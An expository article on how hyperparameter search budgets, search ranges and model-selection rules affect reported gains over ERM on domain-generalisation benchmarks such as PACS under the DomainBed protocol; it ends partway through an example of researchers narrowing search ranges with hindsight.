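# Hyperparameter search budgets and the reliability of reported gains on domain-generalisation benchmarks

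## What the benchmarks measure and where tuning comes in

Domain generalisation is the problem of training a model on data from several sources so that it also works on data from a source not used in training. A classifier trained on scans from three hospitals may do badly at a fourth with different equipment. In image recognition, researchers study the problem on a handful of public datasets. They usually present a new method by showing that it beats ordinary training on those datasets, often by one or two percentage points of accuracy. Every method in such a comparison has settings that someone had to choose, and those choices alone can change the result.

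### The task, through PACS

*Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) introduced PACS, a set of 9,991 images in four styles, called *domains* (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). The classifier has to identify which of seven categories each image shows (dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house or person).

A researcher using PACS trains a model on three of its four domains, such as art, cartoon and photo, and tests it on the fourth, sketch. The first three are the *source domains* and sketch is the *target domain*. Training uses no sketch images, labelled or unlabelled, whereas in the related problem of domain adaptation it may use unlabelled target images. The researcher then repeats the process with cartoon, art and photo as the target in turn, and the headline figure for PACS is the plain average of the four accuracies.

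The original paper shows how such an average behaves. Ordinary training scored 63.3% on art, 63.1% on cartoon, 87.7% on photo and 54.1% on sketch, for an average of 67.05. The new method of Li and colleagues averaged 69.21. That is a gain of 2.16 points, although the method did slightly worse on art. (They used a small network by current standards; larger ones now reach the mid-eighties.)

The average also gives each domain the same weight, whatever its size. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photos, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches in PACS, so photos make up a sixth of the images but a quarter of the score. A method that classifies 67 more photos correctly and changes nothing else gains four points in photo accuracy, which raises its PACS average by one point.

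Two other datasets usually appear beside PACS, and researchers rotate the target domain in the same way.

| Dataset | Images | Classes | Domains | What changes between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 9,991 | 7 | art, cartoon, photo, sketch | style of depiction |
| VLCS | 10,729 | 5 | Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09, PASCAL VOC 2007 | the collection a photo comes from |
| OfficeHome | 15,588 | 65 | art, clipart, product, real-world | style, and the setting of the object |

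VLCS contains only photographs. Its four domains are older collections whose makers chose and framed pictures differently, which is a milder change than going from photos to sketches. Li and colleagues found that training on the other domains, rather than on the test domain itself, lowered accuracy by an average of 20.2% on PACS and 10.0% on VLCS. The smaller drop left less for a method to recover on VLCS, where theirs reached 72.11% accuracy against 72.02% for ordinary training.

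*Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) introduced OfficeHome as a dataset for domain adaptation. It shows everyday objects as artworks, clipart, Amazon product shots without a background, and ordinary camera pictures. Some of its 65 classes have few images, and the smallest class in the art domain has 15.

It is unclear how far scores on these datasets carry over to anything else. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, pointed out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect and label a few. The datasets are also not a random sample from a larger population of tasks. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) accordingly limits its claim to the average over the four benchmarks it used, which seems appropriate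 for most papers in this area.

### The baseline and its rivals

The "ordinary training" in these comparisons is *empirical risk minimisation*, or ERM. The researcher pools the images from the source domains and adjusts the network to make its average error on them as small as possible:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $f$ the network, and $\ell$ a loss that grows as the prediction gets worse. With sketch as the target, the sum runs over the paintings, cartoons and photos, without comparing one domain with another. Researchers normally start with a network already trained to classify ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and continue training it.

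Most rival methods keep this loss and add something that does use the domains. CORAL pushes the network's internal features towards the same mean and covariance in every source domain; invariant risk minimisation (IRM) adds a penalty when the best classifier on top of those features differs between domains; SagNet randomises the style of the training images so that the network has to rely on their content. Each addition has a strength, and somebody has to set it. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) the quantity to minimise is

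$$\sum_{e} R^{e} + \lambda\, D_{e}$$

where $R^{e}$ is the error on source domain $e$, $D_{e}$ measures how far the classifier is from the best one for that domain, and $\lambda$ can be anything from zero upwards. At zero the penalty vanishes and ERM is what remains.

The weight $\lambda$ is a *hyperparameter*, a setting fixed before training. On the photographic and drawn datasets, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz varied four hyperparameters for ERM: the learning rate, the batch size (how many images go into each update), and two settings that discourage overfitting. Their list adds two for IRM and eight for DANN, which matches features by training a second network to guess the domain. The rival methods therefore have more settings than ERM that can be chosen badly or tuned until the results look good.

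### Trials, budgets and repeats

Suppose a researcher wants to tune ERM on PACS with sketch as the target. The *search space* is the list of hyperparameters to vary, with a range and a distribution for each. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, for example, drew the learning rate from between 0.00001 and about 0.0003, uniformly on a logarithmic scale. A *trial* is one training run with one sampled set of hyperparameters. One trial might train on the paintings, cartoons and photos with a learning rate of 0.00006 and a batch size of 20. In *random search*, the researcher draws the settings for each trial independently of earlier trials.

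The *budget* is the number of trials a method gets in one search, per target domain. With a budget of 20, PACS takes 80 trials for each method, since each of the four domains serves as the target once. Budgets vary a good deal. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) reports 20 to 50 trials per algorithm, while *Moment Alignment* (2025) tried only five sets of hyperparameters because computing time was limited. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (2026) chose the two weights specific to its method once, on PACS, and kept them for every dataset instead of running a search per target domain.

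A *seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the images. Running one set of hyperparameters under three seeds shows how much the result varies from those random choices alone. A *repeat* is a complete new run of the search, with new hyperparameters, new initial weights and a new division of the images. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their whole study three times in this way, which makes 4 × 20 × 3 = 240 runs per method on PACS. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) gives the same total for a four-domain benchmark.

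The distinction between seeds and repeats matters because a search can be lucky. If one of 20 draws has an unusually good learning rate for sketches, rerunning the winner with three seeds carries that luck into all three results, and the error bar is small. A repeat runs the search again with new draws. *Reasoning-Driven Multimodal LLM for Domain Generalization* (2026), which tests language models that can read images on these benchmarks, averages three runs with different seeds at one stated configuration, so by the definitions here those are seeds and not repeats.

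The field's terms for repeated runs can mislead. DomainBed is the software that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz released with their paper, and many later authors run their experiments in it. In its manual, Facebook Research's *Welcome to DomainBed* (2020), "trial" means a repeat of the whole search, and the option for the number of sampled settings is `n_hparams`. "Three trials" in a paper that uses DomainBed may therefore mean three complete searches. Other descriptions are harder to interpret. WOODS's *Running a Sweep*, the instructions for a related test suite, describes 20 configurations with three "trial seeds" each, which read literally means reruns of the same configurations. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) describes 20 train-validation splits with three repetitions of each, but a split of the images is not a set of hyperparameters. Readers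 may have to check the code to find out whether new hyperparameters were drawn for each repeat.

### Picking one model

A 20-trial search produces 20 networks, and the researcher picks one using a criterion called the *selection rule*. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three such rules, after randomly splitting every domain into a large part (80%) and a small part (20%). With sketch as the target, this leaves about 4,850 source images for training, 1,212 held-back source images, 786 sketches in the small part, and 3,143 sketches for the final score.

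Under *training-domain validation*, the researcher picks the network with the highest accuracy on the 1,212 held-back paintings, cartoons and photos. This takes little compute and uses no sketches.

*Leave-one-domain-out validation* imitates the real task using only the source domains. For each set of hyperparameters, the researcher trains three networks: one on cartoon and photo, scored on art; one on art and photo, scored on cartoon; and one on art and cartoon, scored on photo. The researcher then picks the set with the best average score and uses it to train a new network on all three sources. Each set of hyperparameters requires three training runs instead of the one needed for training-domain validation.

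*Oracle selection* means picking the network with the highest accuracy on the 786 held-back sketches. A real user, who has no labelled sketches, could not do this. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported oracle scores but said that oracle selection is not a valid way to benchmark. They also allowed only one evaluation on the sketches per set of hyperparameters, at the end of training, so that the results could not also be used to choose when to stop.

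Some papers accept the oracle. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) uses it with 20 trials. *Moment Alignment* defends it as the more realistic rule, on the grounds that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little data from the target domain. That argument has some merit, but a practitioner with a few hundred labelled sketches could also train on them, and then the problem would no longer be domain generalisation.

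### Why tuning is harder here

Tuning is fairly routine in ordinary supervised learning. The training, validation and test images all come from the same pool, so settings that do well on the validation images generally do well on the test images too. On PACS with sketch as the target, the validation images are paintings, cartoons and photos, unless the oracle is used. A network can do well on these by using colour and texture, which pencil sketches have little of, and the validation score will not reveal the problem. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* that nothing guarantees validation and test performance will agree once the test distribution differs from the training distribution.

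In a hypothetical example, trial A gets 1,165 of the 1,212 held-back source images right (96.1%) and trial B gets 1,163 (96.0%). On the sketches, A scores 78% and B scores 81%. Training-domain validation selects A because it got two more source images right, so the reported result is three points lower on sketch and 0.75 of a point lower on the PACS average than it would have been with B. A three-point difference is plausible for this domain, since Yu and colleagues reported 77.1 ± 2.5 for ERM with sketch as the target.

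Leave-one-domain-out validation gets closer to the real problem, because every score comes from a domain the network did not train on. But those networks train on two source domains while the final one trains on three, and settings that work on paintings may not work on sketches. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that choosing a selection rule means assuming something about how the target relates to the sources, and they consider a method without a rule incomplete. They also noticed that some earlier papers did not explain how the hyperparameters were chosen, so they may have been tuned on the test data.

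*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements over recent baselines of more than 2.1 points on PACS, 4.2 on VLCS and 3.1 on OfficeHome, all with the pretrained part of the network frozen. When the whole network was trained, with photo as the target and three seeds, the paper's method scored 95.0 and ERM 95.1. The paper's explanation is that photos resemble ImageNet so closely that there is little left to gain, which is plausible, though it covers only one domain of one dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave ERM and thirteen rivals the same search budget and selection rules, and found no rival more than one point ahead of ERM on average. It is therefore unclear how much of a reported one-point gain over ERM could have come from the hyperparameter search.

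## The DomainBed protocol and what it found

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found it hard to compare the published methods fairly, because the papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing hyperparameters. They therefore reran the methods in one piece of software, DomainBed. The ICLR 2021 version of their study covers fourteen algorithms, including ERM, and seven datasets.

Three of the datasets are PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome. TerraIncognita contains camera-trap pictures of wild animals at four locations, and DomainNet has 586,575 images in six styles. The other two are artificial sets of handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, each domain rotates the digits by a different angle. In Colored MNIST, the digits are red or green, and the correlation between colour and label in two domains is reversed in the third. A network that learns to predict the label from colour in the first two domains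 does far worse than chance on the third.

### The procedure

Outside the digit datasets, every algorithm starts from the same ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet, and trains with the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz pool the images, ignoring any official division into training and test sets. They then split each domain 80/20, using the larger parts for training and the final score and the smaller parts for choosing hyperparameters.

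DomainBed then runs a random search of 20 trials for each algorithm and target domain. The search covers every hyperparameter, including ones that all the algorithms share. CORAL gets one learning rate when sketch is the target and another when photo is, and neither has to match ERM's. This seems fair to the other algorithms, since a learning rate tuned for ERM might not suit a method with an extra penalty.

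All three selection rules then pick from the same 20 sets of hyperparameters, so any difference between their scores within a search comes from which set each rule picks, not from luckier draws.

Finally, they repeat the whole study three times instead of only rerunning it with new seeds. They accept error bars over seeds alone for comparing one method's best result with another's, but not for drawing conclusions about model selection.

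Testing an algorithm on PACS requires training 240 networks, but only 12 contribute to the published average under a given selection rule. Each search yields one selected network, and the search is repeated three times for each of the four targets. ERM's 85.5 is the average of 84.7 on art, 80.8 on cartoon, 97.2 on photo and 79.3 on sketch, each a mean over three repeats.

Leave-one-domain-out validation needs three extra networks for each set of hyperparameters. On PACS, this would add 720 runs per algorithm if targets didn't share networks. Sharing could halve that number, provided the searches for different targets use the same draws. For example, a network trained on cartoons and photos can be used both when sketch is the target and art is left out, and when art is the target and sketch is left out.

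The full study took 58,000 trained models. The seven datasets have 31 domains in total, so testing fourteen algorithms on each domain, with 20 hyperparameter trials and three repeats, would take 31 × 14 × 20 × 3 = 26,040 runs. The extra networks trained for leave-one-domain-out validation presumably account for most of the remainder.

### The main results

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz draw three conclusions. A carefully tuned ERM narrowly beats the best earlier published results on average (81.9 to 81.6 over four datasets). No other method beats ERM by more than one point under the same conditions. And the selection rule affects the results, so researchers who propose a method should also specify a selection rule.

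The table gives the DomainBed results for ERM and four other methods under training-domain validation, with standard errors over the three repeats. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains.

| Algorithm | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | Average of all seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5 ± 0.2 | 77.5 ± 0.4 | 66.5 ± 0.3 | 66.6 |
| CORAL | 86.2 ± 0.3 | 78.8 ± 0.6 | 68.7 ± 0.3 | 67.5 |
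| SagNet | 86.3 ± 0.2 | 77.8 ± 0.5 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 67.2 |
| Mixup | 84.6 ± 0.6 | 77.4 ± 0.6 | 68.1 ± 0.3 | 66.7 |
| IRM | 83.5 ± 0.8 | 78.5 ± 0.5 | 64.3 ± 2.2 | 65.4 |

Four of the thirteen other algorithms averaged higher than ERM (the fourth is MLDG, at 66.7) and nine averaged lower. MMD, which matches feature distributions across domains, had the lowest average, at 63.3. Much of its shortfall comes from DomainNet, where it scored 23.4 ± 9.5 against ERM's 40.9. An error that large over three repeats suggests at least one of the searches went badly wrong.

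The choice of rule moved ERM's own average by more than any rival's lead. ERM scored 66.6 under training-domain validation, 63.2 under leave-one-domain-out validation and 68.7 with the oracle. (The text of the paper puts the oracle's advantage over training-domain validation at 2.3 points, but the figures in its table give 2.1.)

The effect varies widely across datasets. Nearly all of the oracle's advantage comes from Colored MNIST, where ERM gained 6.3 points, and TerraIncognita, where it gained 6.9. On VLCS and OfficeHome, the oracle changed ERM's score by 0.1 points. PACS lies in between, with 83.0 under leave-one-domain-out validation, 85.5 under training-domain validation and 86.7 with the oracle. This 3.7-point spread, for one algorithm with one search budget, makes a PACS score hard to interpret without knowing the selection rule.

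### Does the one-point claim hold?

The claim applies only to the average over seven datasets. On OfficeHome alone, CORAL leads ERM by 2.2 points, and SagNet and Mixup each lead by 1.6.

The gap is also small partly because ERM and CORAL tie on the two MNIST datasets (51.5 on Colored MNIST and 98.0 on Rotated MNIST). Over the other five datasets, ERM averages 63.3 and CORAL 64.6, a gap of 1.3 points. Many later papers report exactly those five, so their averages are not directly comparable with the one-point result, which covers all seven.

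Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that no method improves on ERM's average by more than one point "given any model selection criterion". Even on all seven datasets, this claim is too strong, because their results support it for only two of the three criteria. The next table compares these results with those in the paper's preprint, which covers nine algorithms instead of fourteen.

| Version and selection rule | ERM | Best rival | Lead |
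|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2021, training-domain | 66.6 | CORAL, 67.5 | 0.9 |
| ICLR 2021, leave-one-domain-out | 63.2 | CORAL, 65.0 | 1.8 |
| ICLR 2021, oracle | 68.7 | CORAL, 69.2 | 0.5 |
| Preprint, training-domain | 67.0 | CORAL, 67.2 | 0.2 |
| Preprint, leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | MMD, 64.7 | 0.9 |
| Preprint, oracle | 68.9 | MMD, 69.4 | 0.5 |

In the preprint, the claim is true under all three rules. I can only guess at the reason for the discrepancy, but the sentence is almost identical in both versions, so it may not have been updated when the results changed.

 

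CORAL's 1.8-point lead is also less reliable than it looks, because two of the 31 target domains supply about 1.1 points of it. CORAL scored 59.5 ± 8.2 to ERM's 50.1 ± 0.2 in one domain of Colored MNIST, and 52.4 ± 7.2 to ERM's 34.4 ± 5.6 at one camera location in TerraIncognita. With errors that large, a few lucky searches could have produced most of the gap. On PACS, under the same rule, CORAL was 0.4 of a point behind ERM. The exception therefore counts against the claim as worded, but it is weak evidence that CORAL is almost two points better than ERM.

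Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call their published paper a "living benchmark" and refer readers to the preprint for the latest version. But the preprint still has the older text with nine algorithms, so a reader who follows that advice gets the earlier results.

The older results also show how much scores can change when the same people repeat the same kind of search. Under training-domain validation, CORAL's lead over ERM on OfficeHome was 1.1 points in the preprint and 2.2 in the ICLR version, mostly because ERM's own score fell from 67.5 to 66.5. MMD's seven-dataset average fell from 66.8 to 63.3. Changes to the code may explain part of this, but whatever the cause, a one-point difference on a single dataset was not stable between the two versions.

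### Why the rivals end up close to ERM

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain the similar scores by noting that most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings, as IRM does when its penalty weight is near zero. A search that finds such a setting should do about as well as ERM.

This explains why a competing method should not score far below ERM, but not why so few score above it. Possible reasons include penalties that don't help on these datasets, or a selection rule that fails to find the settings where they do.

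Nor does the search always find the safe setting. For IRM, the penalty weight $\lambda$ came from a range of 0.1 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale, so one draw in six falls below 1. The chance that a search of 20 trials includes at least one such draw is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^{20}\approx 0.97$$

IRM nevertheless finished 2.0 points behind ERM on PACS and 1.2 points behind on average. A weight just below 1 may still be too high, or the selection rule may have picked other trials.

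*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* limits its negative result to its own experimental setting, because a claim such as "algorithm X does not outperform ERM" leaves the setting open and nobody can test every one. Readers must judge how relevant that setting is. The paper also acknowledges that some rivals might beat ERM with better implementations. Within its setting, it reports that no improvement over ERM was statistically significant, and that going beyond 20 trials did not improve results significantly. It recommends using ERM, as a safe choice, or CORAL, which had the highest average.

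The claim also covers only the algorithms they ran. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* introduces a newer method, which trains the classifier against plausible shifts in the data, and tests it with the same budget and training-domain validation. On Colored MNIST it averaged 73.5, compared with 51.5 for ERM in the DomainBed table. A 22-point gain on one dataset would raise a seven-dataset average by about 3.1 points. But on PACS the new method averaged 84.6, almost a point below ERM. It would be hard to infer much about photographs and sketches from success on a dataset whose designers built in a misleading colour cue.

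### How far the protocol is still the standard

Yu and colleagues credit DomainBed with giving later work a common protocol, but they also question how reliably it measures generalisation. Papers from 2025 and 2026 still name it as their protocol, though they follow it in different ways. The 20-trial search is the part they change most often.

*Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* follows the original protocol closely, using 20 configurations, three trial seeds and no target labels for selection. However, it runs only the new method and takes the baseline scores from the 2021 table.

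Other papers use the name "DomainBed" mainly for the way of splitting the data and testing. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes the DomainBed protocol as leaving out each domain in turn, holding back 20% of each source domain to pick a checkpoint (a saved state of the network during training), and averaging over three seeds. *Share First, Route What Remains* (2026) does much the same, with a new data split for each seed. These steps are part of the original procedure, but a paper can follow all of them without running a random search, so a reader can't tell from the name "DomainBed" how many trials each method had.

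Even papers that say they adhere to the DomainBed protocol can depart from it. *DSP-Reg* (2026) states that its procedure "adheres strictly" to DomainBed. It draws the learning rate, weight decay and dropout at random from DomainBed's distributions, but fixes the batch size at 32, which the original search varied. *DGSAM* (Song, Lee and colleagues, 2025) also says it adheres to the protocol, including its hyperparameter tuning, but takes its search space, number of training steps and checkpoint frequency from a 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, and many of its baseline scores from other publications. These choices need not be unfair, but they mean that the new method and the baselines went through different searches.

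The obvious reason for cutting the search is to save compute. *Moment Alignment* uses five sets of hyperparameters with three runs each, so it would need 60 runs on PACS, compared with 240 under the original protocol. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* keeps the 20 trials but runs the experiment twice instead of three times.

An influential earlier shortcut comes from *SWAD* (2021), which proposes averaging a network's weights over the course of training. The paper puts the original search at 4,142 runs per algorithm (58,000 divided by 14) and reduces this to 396 by replacing random draws with a small grid of values, tuning method-specific settings separately, and reusing the hyperparameters from the first data split for the other splits.

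With this search, which takes less compute, ERM's average over five datasets rose from 63.3 to 64.2. That 0.9-point gain is as large as CORAL's lead over ERM in the main DomainBed table. *SWAD* attributes the gain to the better search space. If so, anyone who tunes a new method this way and copies ERM's score from the 2021 table may overstate the method's gain over ERM by nearly a point.

The phrase "leave-one-domain-out" also has two meanings in these papers. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz use it for a selection rule. *DSP-Reg* uses it for the rotation of the target domain, which happens under every rule, and then selects on held-back source images. Song and colleagues use "leave-one-out cross-validation" in the same way. Both papers therefore use what Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call training-domain validation. On PACS, ERM's scores under that rule and under leave-one-domain-out selection differed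 by 2.5 points.

Some recent work reuses parts of DomainBed in more controlled experiments. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* uses DomainBed's unmodified ERM code as its baseline and keeps the data, splits, network and selection rule the same across all conditions.

*When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) drops the random search. For each target domain, all the selection rules choose from the same fixed pool of 64 configurations, spread evenly across six hyperparameters by a Sobol sequence. On VLCS and OfficeHome, the study measures the target accuracy of all 64, which gives the exact gap between each rule's choice and the best configuration in the pool. The trade-off is a smaller network, a ResNet-18 with its early layers frozen. This design suits a study of selection rules better than 20 fresh draws would, but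 its scores are not comparable with those in the DomainBed table.

The DomainBed results table is out of date. A copy of the manual on ecosyste.ms, from a version of the code last changed in July 2024, lists 32 entries under available algorithms, compared with 14 in the ICLR paper. The "current results" it links to date from October 2020 and come from the same version of the code as the paper. For methods added since then, readers have to rely on scores from separate papers, which may have used different hyperparameter searches.

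## Setting the search space

A search can only find settings inside its ranges, and a fixed number of trials covers wider ranges more sparsely. A budget of 20 trials is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ranges. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz list a default value and a sampling distribution for every hyperparameter in DomainBed, and later papers often start from that list and cut it down.

### DomainBed's ranges

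The table gives the entries for networks trained on photographs and drawings. U(a, b) means a uniform draw between a and b. Dropout randomly switches off some of the network's features during training, and weight decay pulls its weights towards zero.

| Hyperparameter | Default | Distribution | Resulting range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.00005 | 10^U(−5, −3.5) | 0.00001 to 0.00032 |
| Batch size | 32 | 2^U(3, 5.5) | 8 to 45 |
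| Dropout | 0 | random choice | 0, 0.1 or 0.5 |
| Weight decay | 0 | 10^U(−6, −2) | 0.000001 to 0.01 |
| IRM: penalty weight | 100 | 10^U(−1, 5) | 0.1 to 100,000 |
| IRM: warm-up steps | 500 | 10^U(0, 4) | 1 to 10,000 |
| DANN: weight of the domain-matching term | 1 | 10^U(−2, 2) | 0.01 to 100 |
| DANN: width of the second network | 256 | 2^U(6, 10) | 64 to 1,024 |
| DANN: depth of the second network | 3 | random choice | 3, 4 or 5 |

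DANN has five more entries of its own, such as the dropout and weight decay of the network that predicts the domain. It also needs two learning rates, one for each network, while ERM needs only one. In total, ERM has four hyperparameters, IRM has six and DANN has thirteen. Each method gets 20 trials per search.

Most of the distributions are uniform in the exponent, which puts more trials at small values than sampling the values themselves uniformly would. For example, learning rates up to 0.00005 receive 47% of the draws, but would receive only 13% if the draws were uniform in the learning rate itself.

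Some ranges include settings that partly disable the method. For example, IRM's penalty takes full weight only after a set number of warm-up steps. Training on PACS lasts 5,000 steps, and about one draw in thirteen gives a warm-up longer than that, so in those runs the penalty never reaches full weight.

The printed ranges are also not always reliable. For Group DRO, a method that gives more weight to domains with larger errors, the table in the paper lists a step size between 0.1 and 10, but the example code in the same appendix samples it between 0.001 and 0.1. Only the second range includes the default of 0.01. For Mixup, the printed range starts at 1, above the default of 0.2. The code is therefore a better source of ranges than the paper for anyone reproducing a DomainBed search.

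### The chance of finding good settings

Suppose that some region of the search space gives clearly better results than the rest, and that a share $p$ of all draws falls in it. One trial misses the region with probability $1-p$. The trials are independent, so all $n$ of them miss with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the chance of at least one hit is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Share of draws in the good region | 5 trials | 20 trials | 60 trials |
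|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 41% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 95% |
| 2.5% | 12% | 40% | 78% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 45% |

If the good region fills 5% of the search space, a 20-trial search has a 64% chance of hitting it. If a researcher doubles the width of one range on the logarithmic scale and the added half contains nothing useful, the region's share falls to 2.5% and the chance of a hit drops to 40%. Keeping the original range but running only ten trials would also give a 40% chance.

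For small $p$, the chance of a hit is close to $1-e^{-np}$, which depends only on the product of the budget $n$ and the share $p$. Twenty trials with a 5% region and 100 trials with a 1% region both succeed about 64% of the time. We therefore can't judge whether 20 trials are enough, or whether a range is too wide, without considering the budget and the ranges together.

DomainBed's three repeats add up to 60 draws per target domain, but the 95% in the table doesn't apply to them because each repeat picks its winner from its own 20 trials. For a region covering 5% of the search space, all three searches hit it only 26% of the time. In 69% of cases, some searches hit it and others miss, and the published mean averages their results.

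Sampling a good setting also doesn't help if the selection rule fails to choose it. The clearest case is in the preprint by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, on the Colored MNIST domain with the reversed colours. IRM scored 10.1 ± 0.2 under training-domain validation and 65.2 ± 0.8 with the oracle, although both rules chose among the same sampled settings. The range contained good penalty weights and the searches found them, but accuracy on the validation images did not favour them. A different range would have helped only if it excluded the settings that the rule wrongly ranked higher.

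### Many hyperparameters, few that matter

By this formula, a search is much less likely to find a good configuration when a method has many hyperparameters. Suppose a draw is good only if every hyperparameter falls in the better half of its range. For ERM, which has four hyperparameters, $(1/2)^4$, or 6.25%, of draws are good, and 20 trials have a 72% chance of including at least one. That chance falls to 27% for IRM, which has six hyperparameters, and to 0.24%, or about one search in 400, for DANN, which has thirteen.

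Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got 83.7% accuracy from DANN on PACS, against 85.5% from ERM. If the search almost never found good settings, the gap would probably be larger. Presumably most of DANN's thirteen hyperparameters can take nearly any value in their ranges without lowering accuracy much.

Bergstra and Bengio (2012), whom Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite for random search, found that on most datasets only a few hyperparameters have much effect, and that the important ones differ from one dataset to another. This makes grid search inefficient. A grid of three learning rates and three dropout values takes nine trials to test only three learning rates, whereas nine random draws would test nine. If dropout makes no difference, six of the grid's nine trials are wasted.

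In a random search, $p$ depends on which hyperparameters matter and how wide their ranges are. The total number of hyperparameters has no effect of its own. If two of DANN's thirteen settings matter and a quarter of each range is good, $p$ is 1/16, which gives the same 72% as in the ERM example.

But adding an important setting to a method does make a search of the same size less likely to find good values. Suppose a quarter of ERM's draws are good, so that 20 trials have a 99.7% chance of including at least one. A second method keeps ERM's settings and adds a penalty weight that works in only a fifth of its range. (For IRM's penalty, a fifth of the range on the logarithmic scale would be roughly 10 to 160.) Only 5% of the second method's draws are then good, and 20 trials have a 64% chance of including one. Although equal budgets are the natural rule for a fair comparison, in this example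 the second method misses its good settings in 36% of searches, compared with 0.3% for ERM.

Bergstra and Bengio studied ordinary supervised learning, so how far their findings apply to domain generalisation is an open question. A hyperparameter could have no effect on accuracy for held-out paintings and photos but a large effect on accuracy for sketches.

### Two narrower search spaces

*SWAD* replaces DomainBed's random draws with a grid that fixes the batch size at 32 and tries learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00003 and 0.00005, the three original dropout values, and weight decays of 0.0001 and 0.000001. This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 combinations. Running them for each of the 22 domains in the paper's five datasets takes 18 × 22 = 396 runs, compared with 4,142 for DomainBed.

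The comparison overstates how much the grid reduces the number of runs. The 4,142 runs cover seven datasets and include the extra networks for leave-one-domain-out validation. On the same five datasets, with training-domain validation only, DomainBed's procedure takes 22 × 20 × 3 = 1,320 runs. Most of the remaining reduction comes from searching once instead of three times, because the number of settings per target falls only from 20 to 18.

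Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022) reused these values in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*. Their method, DiWA, averages the weights of networks from separate training runs, which can fail when the runs used very different hyperparameters. They therefore called DomainBed's ranges "extreme" and the narrower set "mild", and drew 20 trials at random from the mild set for each target domain and data split. The mild set has only 18 combinations, so 20 random draws cover about 12 of them on average, and the rest are repeats. Running each combination once would have covered all 18 with two fewer runs.

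Both papers report ERM scores from their narrower spaces, which the table sets beside the DomainBed scores.

| Dataset | DomainBed's ranges | 18-point grid | Mild ranges, random draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 67.6 | 67.4 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.0 | 44.1 |
| Average | 63.3 | 64.2 | 64.6 |

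The results give little support to *SWAD*'s view that the better search space produced ERM's gain. DomainNet accounts for 0.6 of the 0.9 points, and *SWAD* also tripled training there, from 5,000 steps to 15,000, because the network did not converge in 5,000. Without DomainNet, the gain is 0.3 points, and on PACS, VLCS and OfficeHome together, ERM did very slightly worse with *SWAD*'s search grid.

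The results of Ramé and colleagues have the same problem, since they also trained for 15,000 steps on DomainNet. Their gain on the other four datasets is 0.8 of a point, mostly from TerraIncognita, where DomainBed's own figure has a standard error of 1.8. The gain of about a point on OfficeHome in both papers is less convincing than it looks, because ERM scored 67.5 there in the DomainBed preprint using the wide search ranges.

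On PACS, the mild ranges left ERM's average unchanged at 85.5, but art rose from 84.7 to 87.6 and sketch fell from 79.3 to 76.7. These shifts could be chance, since the standard errors on sketch are about a point, or the milder settings could suit paintings better than sketches.

The coverage formula may explain why ERM gained so little. About 23% of DomainBed's draws have a learning rate and a weight decay within the span of the grid. A wide search of 20 trials therefore contains four or five such draws on average, and 99.5% of these searches contain at least one (ignoring batch size). ERM therefore had little to gain from a search concentrated on that range. A method with a sensitive penalty weight might gain much more, but neither paper tests this.

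Only the change in the number of training steps clearly mattered, and DomainBed doesn't search over that setting. Anyone comparing two search spaces should also look at the settings outside them.

### Narrowing with hindsight

Researchers who narrow a hyperparameter range have to decide which part to keep, and the easiest way is to look at results on the target domain. Yu and colleagues consider this a weakness of DomainBed. The software controls how a model is selected from the trials, but researchers can still use target data to set the search space before the official search begins.

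Suppose a team working on PACS trains a few hundred networks with sketch as the target and finds that a region with 5% of the draws reaches 81% accuracy on sketches, while everything else reaches 78%. The team then publishes a search space that contains only this region, runs 20 trials, and selects on held-back paintings, cartoons and photos, so it can truthfully report that it used training-domain validation.

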